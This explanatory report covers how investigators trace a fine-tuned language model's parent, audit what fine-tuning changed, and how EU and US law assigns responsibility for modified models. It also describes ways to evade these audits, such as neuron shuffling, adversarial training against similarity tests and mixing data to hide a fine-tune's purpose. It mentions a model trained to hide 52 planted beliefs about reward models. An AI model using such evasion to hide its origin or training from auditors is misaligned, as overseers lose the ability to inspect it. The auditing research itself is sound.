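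Whether these traces count as the model's own values depends partly on what "own" means. If it means that nobody else put the values there, no model has any, but people also get many of their values from parents and schools. If it means tendencies that are stable across situations and resist attempts to change them, models have some, though their political opinions seem to be among the weaker ones. The campaign in the example could therefore change its model's views on tax fairly easily, but it couldn't assume that the firm's and the developer's influence had gone. It would need to test the exact version it planned to release, including any quantised copy.

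## Can an outsider trace a model's parent and find out what fine-tuning changed?

Outsiders can usually identify a model's parent if the weights of both models are public, and can sometimes do so from the model's answers alone. Finding out what fine-tuning changed is harder. The best methods need both the parent and the fine-tuned model, and they work best when the fine-tuning data covered one narrow subject.

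Public records are often little help in tracing a model's parent, because the parent label on Hugging Face is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which over 60% of the site's models documented no parent. Companies that offer a model only as a service don't have to publish a label, and a forgotten identifier, rather than a test, exposed Cursor's use of Kimi.

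### Comparing weights

Before pretraining, a developer fills a model's grids with random numbers. Two models pretrained separately therefore have unrelated numbers at the same positions, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes each number only slightly, so a derivative's numbers still closely match its parent's at each position.

The simplest measure of this match is cosine similarity. If a and b are the two models' weights, listed in the same order, then

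similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists position by position and adding up the results. Dividing by the lengths |a| and |b| removes the effect of overall size. The result is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a quantised copy of Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

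Their free tool, modelDNA, combines cosine similarity with three other comparisons:

- how widely the weights are spread in each layer
- the short lists of numbers that shift or rescale activations between steps
- the singular values of some grids, which measure how strongly a grid stretches its inputs along its main directions

The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of the 15 gigabytes in a seven-billion-weight model and takes about two minutes on a laptop. It turns the four comparisons into a probability and reports a match only if that probability is 0.90 or above.

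Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 derivatives whose parents were well documented, with eight candidate parents for each. The tool picked the right parent every time. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it gave any of 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66. Every related pair therefore scored higher than every unrelated one, which is an AUROC of 1.0. The sample is small, though, and finding no false matches in 107 pairs is compatible with an actual false-match rate of nearly 3%.

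Some derivatives have several parents, because people merge models by averaging their weights. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the parents' weights, the merged model's are roughly

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃

and modelDNA can estimate the proportions α. The creator of Monarch-7B published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It needs a list of candidate parents to do this. When the researchers gave it a merged model's grandparents but left out its true parent, it produced proportions that looked like a recipe and weren't one.

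Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. For example, a comparison would correctly identify Llama as an ancestor of the 70-billion-weight R1 1776, but it would find no match with DeepSeek's full-sized R1, whose answers passed on the refusals on Chinese politics.

### Can someone disguise a copy?

Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can shuffle the model's neurons, the units that compute its intermediate numbers. In one common part of a language model, a grid of weights called W_in computes a list of intermediate numbers, and a second grid, W_out, reads them. If they reorder the list and adjust both grids to match, the model gives the same answers as before, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) did this to derivatives from four well-known model families,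 and cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal.

Their own test gets round the problem by multiplying the two grids. If P is the reordering, then

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

because Pᵀ undoes P. The product, M, is the same whatever order the neurons are in. Independently trained models also share a pattern in M, a tendency for the numbers on its diagonal to be similar, so the researchers subtract the average of the diagonal:

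R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the width of the grid, and I is a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then compute the cosine similarity between the two models' R at each layer and average the results.

The test perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones among 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs involving language models with 30 million weights. Among full-sized models, two close derivatives of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 and 0.996, while seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored below 0.001. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 extensively on code, scored 0.336. This is still far above the unrelated models' scores, but it shows that heavy retraining weakens the signal.

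Someone can also train a model specifically to defeat the test. In a small network, Thakur and Khoury found that lowering the score to the threshold for unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. Someone determined to hide a model's origin might well accept the smaller loss. The test also requires both models to have the same depth and width, and it doesn't show which of two matching models is the parent, so that has to be established from release dates or other records.

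*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether two models are related, which can compare models with different numbers of layers. The test multiplies grids of weights from the attention layers, takes the singular values of the products, and looks for the best alignment between the two models' layers. On 55 pairs that included merged, cut-down and disguised models, two versions of the test had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. F1 combines precision, the share of pairs labelled as related that really are, with recall, the share of related pairs the test finds. The researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on those same pairs, so the test would probably make more mistakes on new models.

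Claims about a model's ancestry need care, as the best-known dispute shows. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the attention weights in each layer and found that the two models' figures correlated at 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim. Wang and colleagues later found that Pangu most resembled Qwen2.5-14B and a derivative of it, but they call this a potential connection that needs further evidence.

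### Rebuilding a family tree from probabilities

An outsider who can't see a model's weights can sometimes still learn the probability it gives to each token of a chosen text, because some hosting services and programs return these probabilities. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) use them to work out which model in a group came from which.

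Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and that later derivatives inherit much of the rise. For each training task, the tester measures how much the average log-probability changes between a possible parent and a possible child. The score for that pair is

score = largest rise − max(second-largest rise, size of largest fall)

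A true parent and child should differ by one rise, on the task that the child was trained on. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a base model on tax questions, then fine-tunes the tax model on HR questions. With invented numbers, the comparison looks like this:

| Proposed relationship | Change on tax | Change on HR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model is the parent of the HR model | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
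| Tax model is the parent of the HR model | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| HR model is the parent of the tax model | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The second row has the highest score and is correct. The third has the same two models in the wrong order, and its score is negative, which is how the method detects which model descends from the other. An algorithm then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. When given the actual training examples, the method matched 74% of models to the right parent. Guessing would match about 17% in a seven-model tree. A simpler method, based on how often the models' predictions agree, matched 62%.

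An outsider rarely has the training examples. With other examples of the same kind, accuracy fell to 55.8%, only slightly better than the simpler method's 50.7%. On model trees that start from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell to 23.3%, worse than assuming that every model came directly from the base model.

The experiment was also easier than a real investigation. The researchers gave the method the root model and the list of tasks used, and no model was missing from any tree. Someone trying to reconstruct Qwen's descendants on Hugging Face would face private models and undocumented training. Comparing weights works far better where they are available. In the same experiment, it recovered every link between models, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

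### Testing a model through its answers

A chatbot on a company's website may offer nothing but text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation:

1. Collect up to 3,000 unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate".
2. Ask the suspect model, the possible parents and a set of unrelated control models for the next token.
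3. Calculate how often each of the other models agrees with the suspect.
4. Name the possible parent that agrees most, but only if its lead over every other model is too large to put down to chance.

The controls matter because unrelated models often give the same output. Among 57 small pretrained models, the average pair gave the same token 33% of the time. Two sizes of GPT-2 matched 64% of the time, presumably because OpenAI trained them on similar data.

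Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face, one with 1 to 4 billion weights per model and the other with under a billion. Precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Asking more questions raised recall but lowered precision, because the more sensitive test also picked up similarities unrelated to ancestry. A poor choice of controls did much more harm. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones.

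These results may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. The models were small by current standards, and nobody was trying to evade the test. A chatbot may also reply to an unfinished sentence by asking what the user meant, instead of continuing it.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs only written answers from the suspect model, though preparing the questions requires the possible parent's next-token scores. This would suit a developer checking whether someone else's service runs on its model. The test, too, assumes that the suspect model's operator doesn't detect the questions or alter the answers.

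### How many accusations would be wrong?

Precision, the share of accusations that are right, depends on how many of the tested models are really derivatives. Most of the models in this benchmark were, so the 90% precision could be lower where derivatives are less common. The collection of smaller models had 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known parent.

At 80% recall, the test finds 306 of the 383 derivatives. If those are 90% of the matches it reports, another 34 matches are wrong. If we assume for now that all 34 involve the 148 independent models, the test wrongly links 23% of them to a parent. Suppose a journalist runs it on 1,000 chatbots, of which only 50 derive from one of the possible parents.

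| | Benchmark | Journalist's chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| True derivatives | 383 | 50 |
| Independent models | 148 | 950 |
| Correct accusations | 306 | 40 |
| Wrong accusations | 34 | 218 |
| Share of accusations that are wrong | 10% | about 85% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but most of the journalist's accusations are false because there are so many more independent models to accuse. A test with 95% precision and 90% recall on the benchmark would still make about 72% of those accusations wrongly.

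This may be too pessimistic. Some of the 34 errors could be derivatives that the test matched to the wrong parent. If the errors were spread evenly over all 531 models in the benchmark, the journalist would make about 64 wrong accusations alongside the 40 correct ones. Some of the 34 might not be errors. The researchers relied partly on model names, descriptions and uploaders' labels to decide which models were related, so a few of the "independent" models may be undocumented derivatives.

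Matches are much more reliable when the journalist already suspects a particular parent. If the journalist has reason to think that the 50 chatbots come from one model, they can ignore matches with the other 56 possible parents. If the 218 wrong matches are spread evenly over all 57, only about four would be with the suspected model, compared with around 40 correct ones. Nikolić and colleagues likewise found precision close to 100% when they tested one suspected parent at a time. However, wrong matches can cluster on models similar to the true parent, as with the two sizes of GPT-2.

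An answers-only test is therefore a reasonable way to check a specific suspicion but a poor way to search thousands of chatbots for offenders. A match in a broad search is a reason to ask the company for its weights or records before publishing anything.

### What did the training change?

Once investigators know a model's parent, they still have to find out what fine-tuning changed. With newer model-diffing methods, they can look for changes without a list of questions, so they don't have to guess the right subjects.

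Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a known purpose. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, others gave risky financial advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on nothing but lists of numbers. The method has four steps:

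1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, and record the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words, by inserting it into a prompt and seeing which tokens become most likely.
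4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, which exaggerates the effect of the training.

The web texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the difference still indicates what the fine-tuning was about. When the researchers asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the exaggerated version's output included a "cozy cat coffee". For the same kind of request, the model trained on bad financial advice produced advice to triple one's risk.

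The researchers then gave these results to GPT-5, which acted as an automated auditor and could ask both models a few questions. Another model graded GPT-5's description of the training from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad subject, and a score of 4 or more required specific details.

| What the auditor had | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
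| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Access to activations made far more difference than extra questions. But even the best auditor usually missed the details. For example, it could detect that someone had trained a model on technical baking instructions, but could not identify all the false facts in them.

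The method can also help when an intermediate version is missing. Minder and colleagues compared base models with versions that had gone through ordinary assistant training and then a narrow fine-tuning. The auditor did about as well as when it had the assistant to compare with. If a campaign fine-tunes a firm's unpublished assistant, an investigator with only the developer's base model might still recognise the campaign's subject. The comparison wouldn't show how much of the model's political lean came from the firm.

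### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues raise the main objection to these results themselves, which is that real fine-tuning is rarely so narrow. Every example in their baking data was about baking, so a model could reduce its training penalty by always favouring baking, which is a kind of overfitting. When the researchers removed the activation difference, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

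Broader training left much less of a trace. Fine-tuning a base model into a general assistant left little or no readable trace, and training on a broad specialist field left an intermediate amount.

The researchers also mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. They kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added different amounts of web text:

- With 4,000 web documents, the traces were already much weaker. In Llama 3.2 1B they disappeared, though the model also learned the false facts less well.
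- With 40,000, no auditor scored above 2 on average.
- With 80,000, the exaggerated answers were almost as unrevealing as ordinary ones in all three models.

Someone who wants to hide the purpose of a fine-tuning can therefore do so with little effort and without knowing how the audit works. Many people would hide it by accident, since mixing in general data is a standard way to preserve a model's other abilities. Mixing can also weaken the intended effect, but it doesn't always remove it. When Graham and colleagues mixed their left-leaning economics examples with an equal number of neutral ones, about half of the political shift remained. The two experiments used different models and data, so they aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a slant could remain even when mixing removes its trace from the activations.

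### Comparing the models' next-token scores

A later method copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. These scores, called logits, are what a model computes just before it converts them into probabilities. For each token, the change is

Δ(token) = logit in fine-tuned model − logit in original model

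The researchers look at the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts and note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. They then count which tokens appear most often across all 30,000 positions. A model trained on baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in the middle of a football report. The word would still be far too unlikely to appear in an answer, so someone chatting with the model would never notice, but it would be among the 100 tokens at many positions.

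On a small Qwen model trained on the false baking facts, this method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two web documents per baking document. The automated auditor also scored higher with it. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparison covered only one model and one set of facts, and used only the weaker of Minder and colleagues' two ways of translating activations into words.

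A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models give recipes a higher score if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Human teams have spent tens of hours auditing models of this kind, and some failed. One pass of Diff Mining over web text found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", several chemical elements and the programming language Kotlin.

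That is an impressive start for an auditor, but it's less than finding a third of the beliefs, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list and matched the words to it. Someone without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to find out what the model did with it. The choice of text also affects which words appear. Text in Spanish and other languages produced many colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish that the English text had not revealed.

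The method can also miss the change that matters most to an investigator. The researchers applied it to the 70-billion-weight Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and the top words included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These reflect R1's style of reasoning but do not reveal the political refusals that Rager and colleagues found in the same model.

Neither diffing study included a model trained to favour a political party. Training on right-leaning economics would probably leave economic vocabulary near the top of the list, but an auditor reading the list might miss that the model's answers on crime had changed too. Diffing can help the auditor choose which questions to ask the model first, but it doesn't replace asking them.

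### Who can find out what?

Diff Mining needs full sets of scores from both models, and the models must split text into the same tokens. Comparing activations requires the weights. An outsider's findings therefore depend mostly on how much access they have to the models.

| Party | Typical access | What it can learn about the parent | What it can learn about the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator able to obtain a company's files | Weights of each version, perhaps the training data | Strong evidence of shared ancestry, even after some kinds of disguise | The subject of narrow training, differences in answers between versions, and the data itself if the company kept it |
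| Journalist investigating a published model | Weights of the model and of possible parents | Strong evidence of shared ancestry, often with free tools | The subject of narrow training and differences in answers, but not the data |
| Rival that suspects a service of copying its model | Its own model in full and the service's answers | Fairly good evidence for or against its own model as the parent | Differences in answers only |
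| User of a chatbot | Answers | A weak hint at most | Whatever the user's own questions happen to reveal |

A journalist investigating a service with unpublished weights has much the same access as a user, but more time to run tests. Even the regulator can't detect distillation by comparing weights, and would have to look for it in the training data or the company's records.

None of these tests can identify the person who trained a model. If two strangers fine-tune the same parent on the same public dataset with the same settings, their models will be almost identical, and the weights will contain no record of who trained them. Identifying the person takes other evidence, such as the account that uploaded the model, the bill for the computers or a former employee's account. Website records and John Mark Dougan's own public remarks, rather than the leftover text in the articles, linked him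 to the CopyCop operation.

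## Who answers in law for a model that someone else has changed?

In the European Union, the company that publishes a model has duties concerning the model, and whoever turns it into a chatbot has duties to the people who talk to it. Someone who fine-tunes the model rarely counts as its developer, because the EU's test requires a very large amount of training. American law mostly regulates particular uses, such as bots that pretend to be people to win votes, regardless of who made or changed the model.

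### Provider, modifier and deployer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot. The provider of either is, roughly, whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. A system and the model inside it can have different providers, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*.

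Suppose a texting company builds a chatbot on Llama for a political party in Ireland. Meta is the provider of the model, the texting company is the provider of the system, and the party is the deployer. If the party sets up the chatbot itself, it is both provider and deployer of the system. These roles can be harder to assign in real products. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that when a system combines several components, gaps in the definitions leave it unclear where the system's boundaries lie and therefore who has which duties.

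A language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation requirement but not the other two. The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. For example, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires anyone with more than a certain number of users to get extra permission, as Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does.

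Models trained with more than 10^25 operations get no such exemption, and their providers must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious effects on public security or fundamental rights. None of the duties for smaller models concerns the opinions a model expresses.

### The one-third test

The AI Act doesn't specify how much someone has to change a model before becoming its provider. The European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses computing power:

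modifier's training operations > ⅓ × original model's training operations

Full fine-tuning trains the same number of weights as the original training did, so a modifier crosses the line by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, so the line is 2.5 × 10^23, or roughly 5 trillion tokens. A job that large would be some 3.5 million times the size of the thousand-example job costed earlier, and would cost around $760,000 in rented chips instead of 22 cents.

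Perplexity's retraining for R1 1776 took perhaps 1.3 × 10^19 operations, which is far below the limit. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model, and Perplexity used only about 1/2,500 of even that. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, says it used three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the original model. That is nine times the limit, so Anysphere would probably count as the provider of a new model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU.

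Anyone worried about a model's politics would want the test to give the opposite results in these two cases. Perplexity set out to change a model's political answers but stays below the threshold, while Cursor trained a model to write code and exceeds it.

Even above the threshold, the modifier only has to document the changes and the data used to make them. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier also has to assess and reduce the new model's risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes all this as happening only in exceptional circumstances. A company can also become a model's provider without training anything, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a product that it sells there.

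### Does computing power measure the right thing?

The European Commission chose computing power as the measure partly because a provider can estimate it fairly easily, and because it combines the number of weights and the amount of training data in one figure. A modification large enough to reach the limit probably uses a lot of data, which makes the copyright duties relevant, and it could change a model's risks in ways the original provider couldn't foresee. Making the limit relative avoids penalising people who modify small models. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit, and calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

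These are good reasons for using computing power to decide who should write documentation, but computing power is a poor guide to whether a model's answers have changed. Training on Graham and colleagues' economics answers, for example, shifted GPT-4.1's political opinions but barely affected its mathematics score. The Commission might not consider that a significant change, since the model could do the same things as before. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the test doesn't measure changes in opinion.

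Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, criticise an earlier draft of the guidelines that had the same one-third limit. They point out that even minimal fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways, and that someone could train a powerful model on hate speech without anyone having a duty to assess the result. They would keep the limit but add a short risk review. A modifier below the limit would still become a provider if the review found a major new risk. Training on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the review, but training on data known to be heavily biased would not.

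This would catch more of the changes that matter, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as a major risk. That is easy enough when a model gives instructions for building weapons. But if a model has become more hostile to environmental regulation, the regulator would be deciding which political opinions are dangerous, and many people would reasonably object.

Another option is to test the model's behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, suggest comparing either the two models' abilities or their individual answers. Comparing abilities would have missed most of what changed in GPT-4.1, whereas comparing answers would have found it if the questions had covered the right subjects. The researchers leave policymakers to decide how large a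 difference makes a modified model a new one. They also recommend experiments to test how well measures such as computing power predict changes in behaviour.

### What a small modifier must still do

A modifier below the threshold still has duties if they offer a product or use one at work. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but, according to the law firm Steptoe, did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. The table shows the current dates.

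| Duty in the EU | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy, data summary and, unless exempt, documentation | Model provider | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Label political advertising and name its sponsor | Sponsor, advertising firms and publisher | 10 October 2025 |
| Tell people they are talking to a machine, unless it's obvious | System provider | 2 August 2026 |
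| Put machine-readable marks in AI output | System provider | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| Label AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Extra rules for listed high-risk uses | System provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |

The middle three rows come from Article 50 of the Act. This article applies regardless of a system's risk class, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The extra time for marking the output of older systems, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes, ended on 2 December. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

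The duty to label text does not apply to articles that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. An ordinary newspaper that uses a model to tidy its copy can rely on this exception. CopyCop would have trouble doing so, because it published text with a model's remarks still in it, which suggests that nobody had reviewed it.

The high-risk list includes systems meant to influence how people vote. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that a new use can move a system into a higher risk class. From December 2027, a campaign that turns a general chatbot into a tool for persuading voters could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it only wrote a system prompt. This test suits political persuasion much better than the one-third test, because it depends on the model's purpose.

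Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk takes on a provider's duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer might try to avoid those duties by changing the model's behaviour with prompts, then arguing that the system hadn't substantially changed.

The political advertising rules apply whether or not AI is involved. They probably cover a campaign's paid chatbot messages, though it is less clear how to label a conversation in which each reply is new. Consumer law forbids businesses from misleading customers, so it could apply to a shop's chatbot trained to exaggerate the benefits of supplements, but not to a campaign's arguments about tax.

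Defamation and other private claims mostly fall under national law. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to act once it knew that its automatic search suggestions violated someone's rights. Hacker and Holweg think courts will apply the same principle to language models and expect each party to do what is reasonable given its control over the output. A company that runs a fine-tuned chatbot can block a false accusation when someone complains, but Meta can't do that for a copy of Llama on someone else's server.

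The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also allows claims against manufacturers, including anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. It might help someone harmed by a health assistant that endorses stopping antipsychotics, as one of Graham and colleagues' models did, but it does not help a voter who received slanted answers.

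Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act should also count as a manufacturer under the directive. If courts adopted this view and applied the one-third test from the Commission's guidelines, almost every modifier would escape product liability. Courts don't have to apply that test, since the Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to liability.

### American law on bots and campaigns

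The United States has no federal law that assigns responsibility for a modified model, and Congress hasn't passed any of the three main frontier AI bills before it. State laws cover some uses. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law defines "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it is arguable whether it covers ordinary text messages like those campaigns sent in 2026.

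Utah requires a business's chatbot to disclose that it is AI when a customer clearly asks, but that rule covers consumer transactions, not campaigning. More than half the states regulate AI in election material. Most of those laws deal with fake images, audio or video, and a chatbot that makes its own arguments in text usually falls outside them.

These duties don't depend on which model someone uses or whether they fine-tuned it. A campaign that runs a modified Qwen on its own server has the same duties as one that uses ChatGPT. Enforcement differs, though, because state officials would probably learn about the self-hosted chatbot only if a voter complained.

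The First Amendment limits how much further states can go. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from an American group that favours open models, argues that the amendment also limits the government's power to restrict publishing model weights. Requiring a bot to identify itself is probably easier to defend in court than regulating its arguments, because the operator can still make the same arguments.

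### Should a publisher answer for changes it could foresee?

In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, listed a lack of clear accountability among the possible risks of open weights.

The best argument for holding developers responsible is that they know some people will misuse what they publish. Removing the safeguards from some open-weight models takes only minutes, according to Tech Policy Press. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter against banning open weights, accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. A developer's last good chance to prevent harm is therefore before publication. One developer can also test a model more cheaply than thousands of modifiers can, and the developer may be the only party an injured person can find.

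Existing law offers some support for this. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio ruling that a product can be defective if it isn't designed to guard against foreseeable misuse. Fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of open weights, since allowing it is one of the main reasons to publish them.

The main objection is that a developer may have no way to comply except by not publishing. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists duties that lawmakers could place on original developers, such as preventing large fine-tuning runs or revoking access from customers who remove safeguards. Only a company with a paid fine-tuning service could do either. A developer that publishes its weights could still test how the model behaves after likely modifications and publish warnings. These measures also have limits, since Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much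 a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour.

California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect on 2 August 2026, covers large providers of AI that generates images, audio or video. They must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the hidden marks in the output. Revoking the licence gives the provider a legal claim against a customer who has downloaded the weights, but it doesn't stop the model from running.

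The EU has reached a partial compromise for one kind of harm. Its 2026 amendments prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers must guard against misuse they can reasonably foresee, which the European Parliament and Council say includes people getting round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". The two bodies also take open-source release into account when judging what corrective measures are reasonable. It is still unresolved whether "significant" covers a few minutes of LoRA training, which is trivial to do but changes how the model works.

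When both the developer and the modifier might be responsible, Hacker and Holweg would assign liability by causation. If the original model rarely produces the harmful output, only the modifier would be liable. If it already produced that output in a statistically significant share of tests, the original provider would be liable, and the two could share liability if both contributed. This approach requires someone to have kept the earlier version. It is also harder to apply when the effects of different stages interact. In the invented example of the campaign's tax speeches, neither earlier version argued against environmental regulation, so the campaign alone would be liable, even though two thirds of the shift also depended on the firm's training.

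The case for holding publishers responsible is reasonably strong when someone removes a safeguard and a person gets hurt, but weak when someone adds a political slant. Developers have no known test to confirm that their model can resist such a change, and a court would struggle to describe what a careful developer should have done. The Abundance Institute would rather pursue people who cause concrete harm, whatever kind of model they use. That approach suits political slant better, provided the person responsible can be found.

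### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

A proposal from October 2026 would encourage American companies to publish more weights. AI labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which can make competitors nervous about working together. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July, according to the Taiwanese news report *抗衡中國開源AI影響力 美國擬推「安全港」促模型穩定釋出* (林, 2026). Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would help keep the law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

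The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that, as a condition of using the safe harbour, labs commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The proposal is based on the idea that developers choose Qwen and DeepSeek partly because irregular American releases are hard to plan a product around. Regular releases would give people who modify models more parent models to choose from, and fewer of the modified models would inherit dispositions shaped by Chinese content rules.

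This safe harbour would protect labs that share information about threats. It wouldn't protect them from lawsuits over what someone did with a modified model, and publishing more weights could expose them to more such lawsuits. Public Knowledge (2024), an American consumer group, discussed a different safe harbour, based on certification and testing of open models, that deals with liability more directly. Under either plan, the evaluation would need to include versions with the safeguards trained out, because a model could otherwise pass with safeguards that many modifiers won't keep.

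### When the operator is anonymous or abroad

On paper, the EU's AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, and a foreign provider of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission can also request access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers are effective against companies such as Meta or Alibaba, which can be identified and have offices and European customers to lose.

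The rules do very little about a stranger who uploads a fine-tuned model under a false name. If the training was below the one-third threshold, the uploader isn't the provider of a new model. A hobbyist may also fall outside the rules because they aren't acting commercially. Hugging Face doesn't become the provider instead, because the European Commission treats whoever developed and uploaded a model as its provider, not the site that hosts it.

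Direct penalties can achieve little against operators abroad, as the CopyCop case shows. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow organisation linked to the network, in December 2024. By September 2025, CopyCop had since launched around 300 more websites. The EU bans foreign sponsors from buying political advertising in the three months before an election, and the US bans foreign spending on American elections, but neither can easily collect a fine in Moscow.

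Authorities have more influence over the companies these operators depend on. Web hosts, domain registrars and social networks can remove a fake newspaper without knowing which model wrote it. American phone carriers require organisations that send bulk texts to register. If the sender of the "Friends for Peace" texts had registered properly, a regulator could probably have identified the sender through the carrier.

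## Would restricting or hardening open weights limit who can shape models?

Restricting new releases could slow the spread of the most dangerous abilities, but it would barely limit who can give a model a slant. Models that are already public write well enough to produce slanted text, and changing the views expressed in their output is cheap. Hardening has a similar limit. Developers have had some success keeping knowledge about weapons out of models, but a political slant requires no special knowledge that they could remove.

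| Proposal | Who would have to act | Effect on catastrophic misuse | Effect on imposed slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences or bans for new releases | Developer | Delays access to new abilities | Almost none |
| Export controls | Developer | Strong for hosted models, weak for published weights | Almost none |
| Duties on hosting sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Makes altered models harder to find | Could reveal a model's parent |
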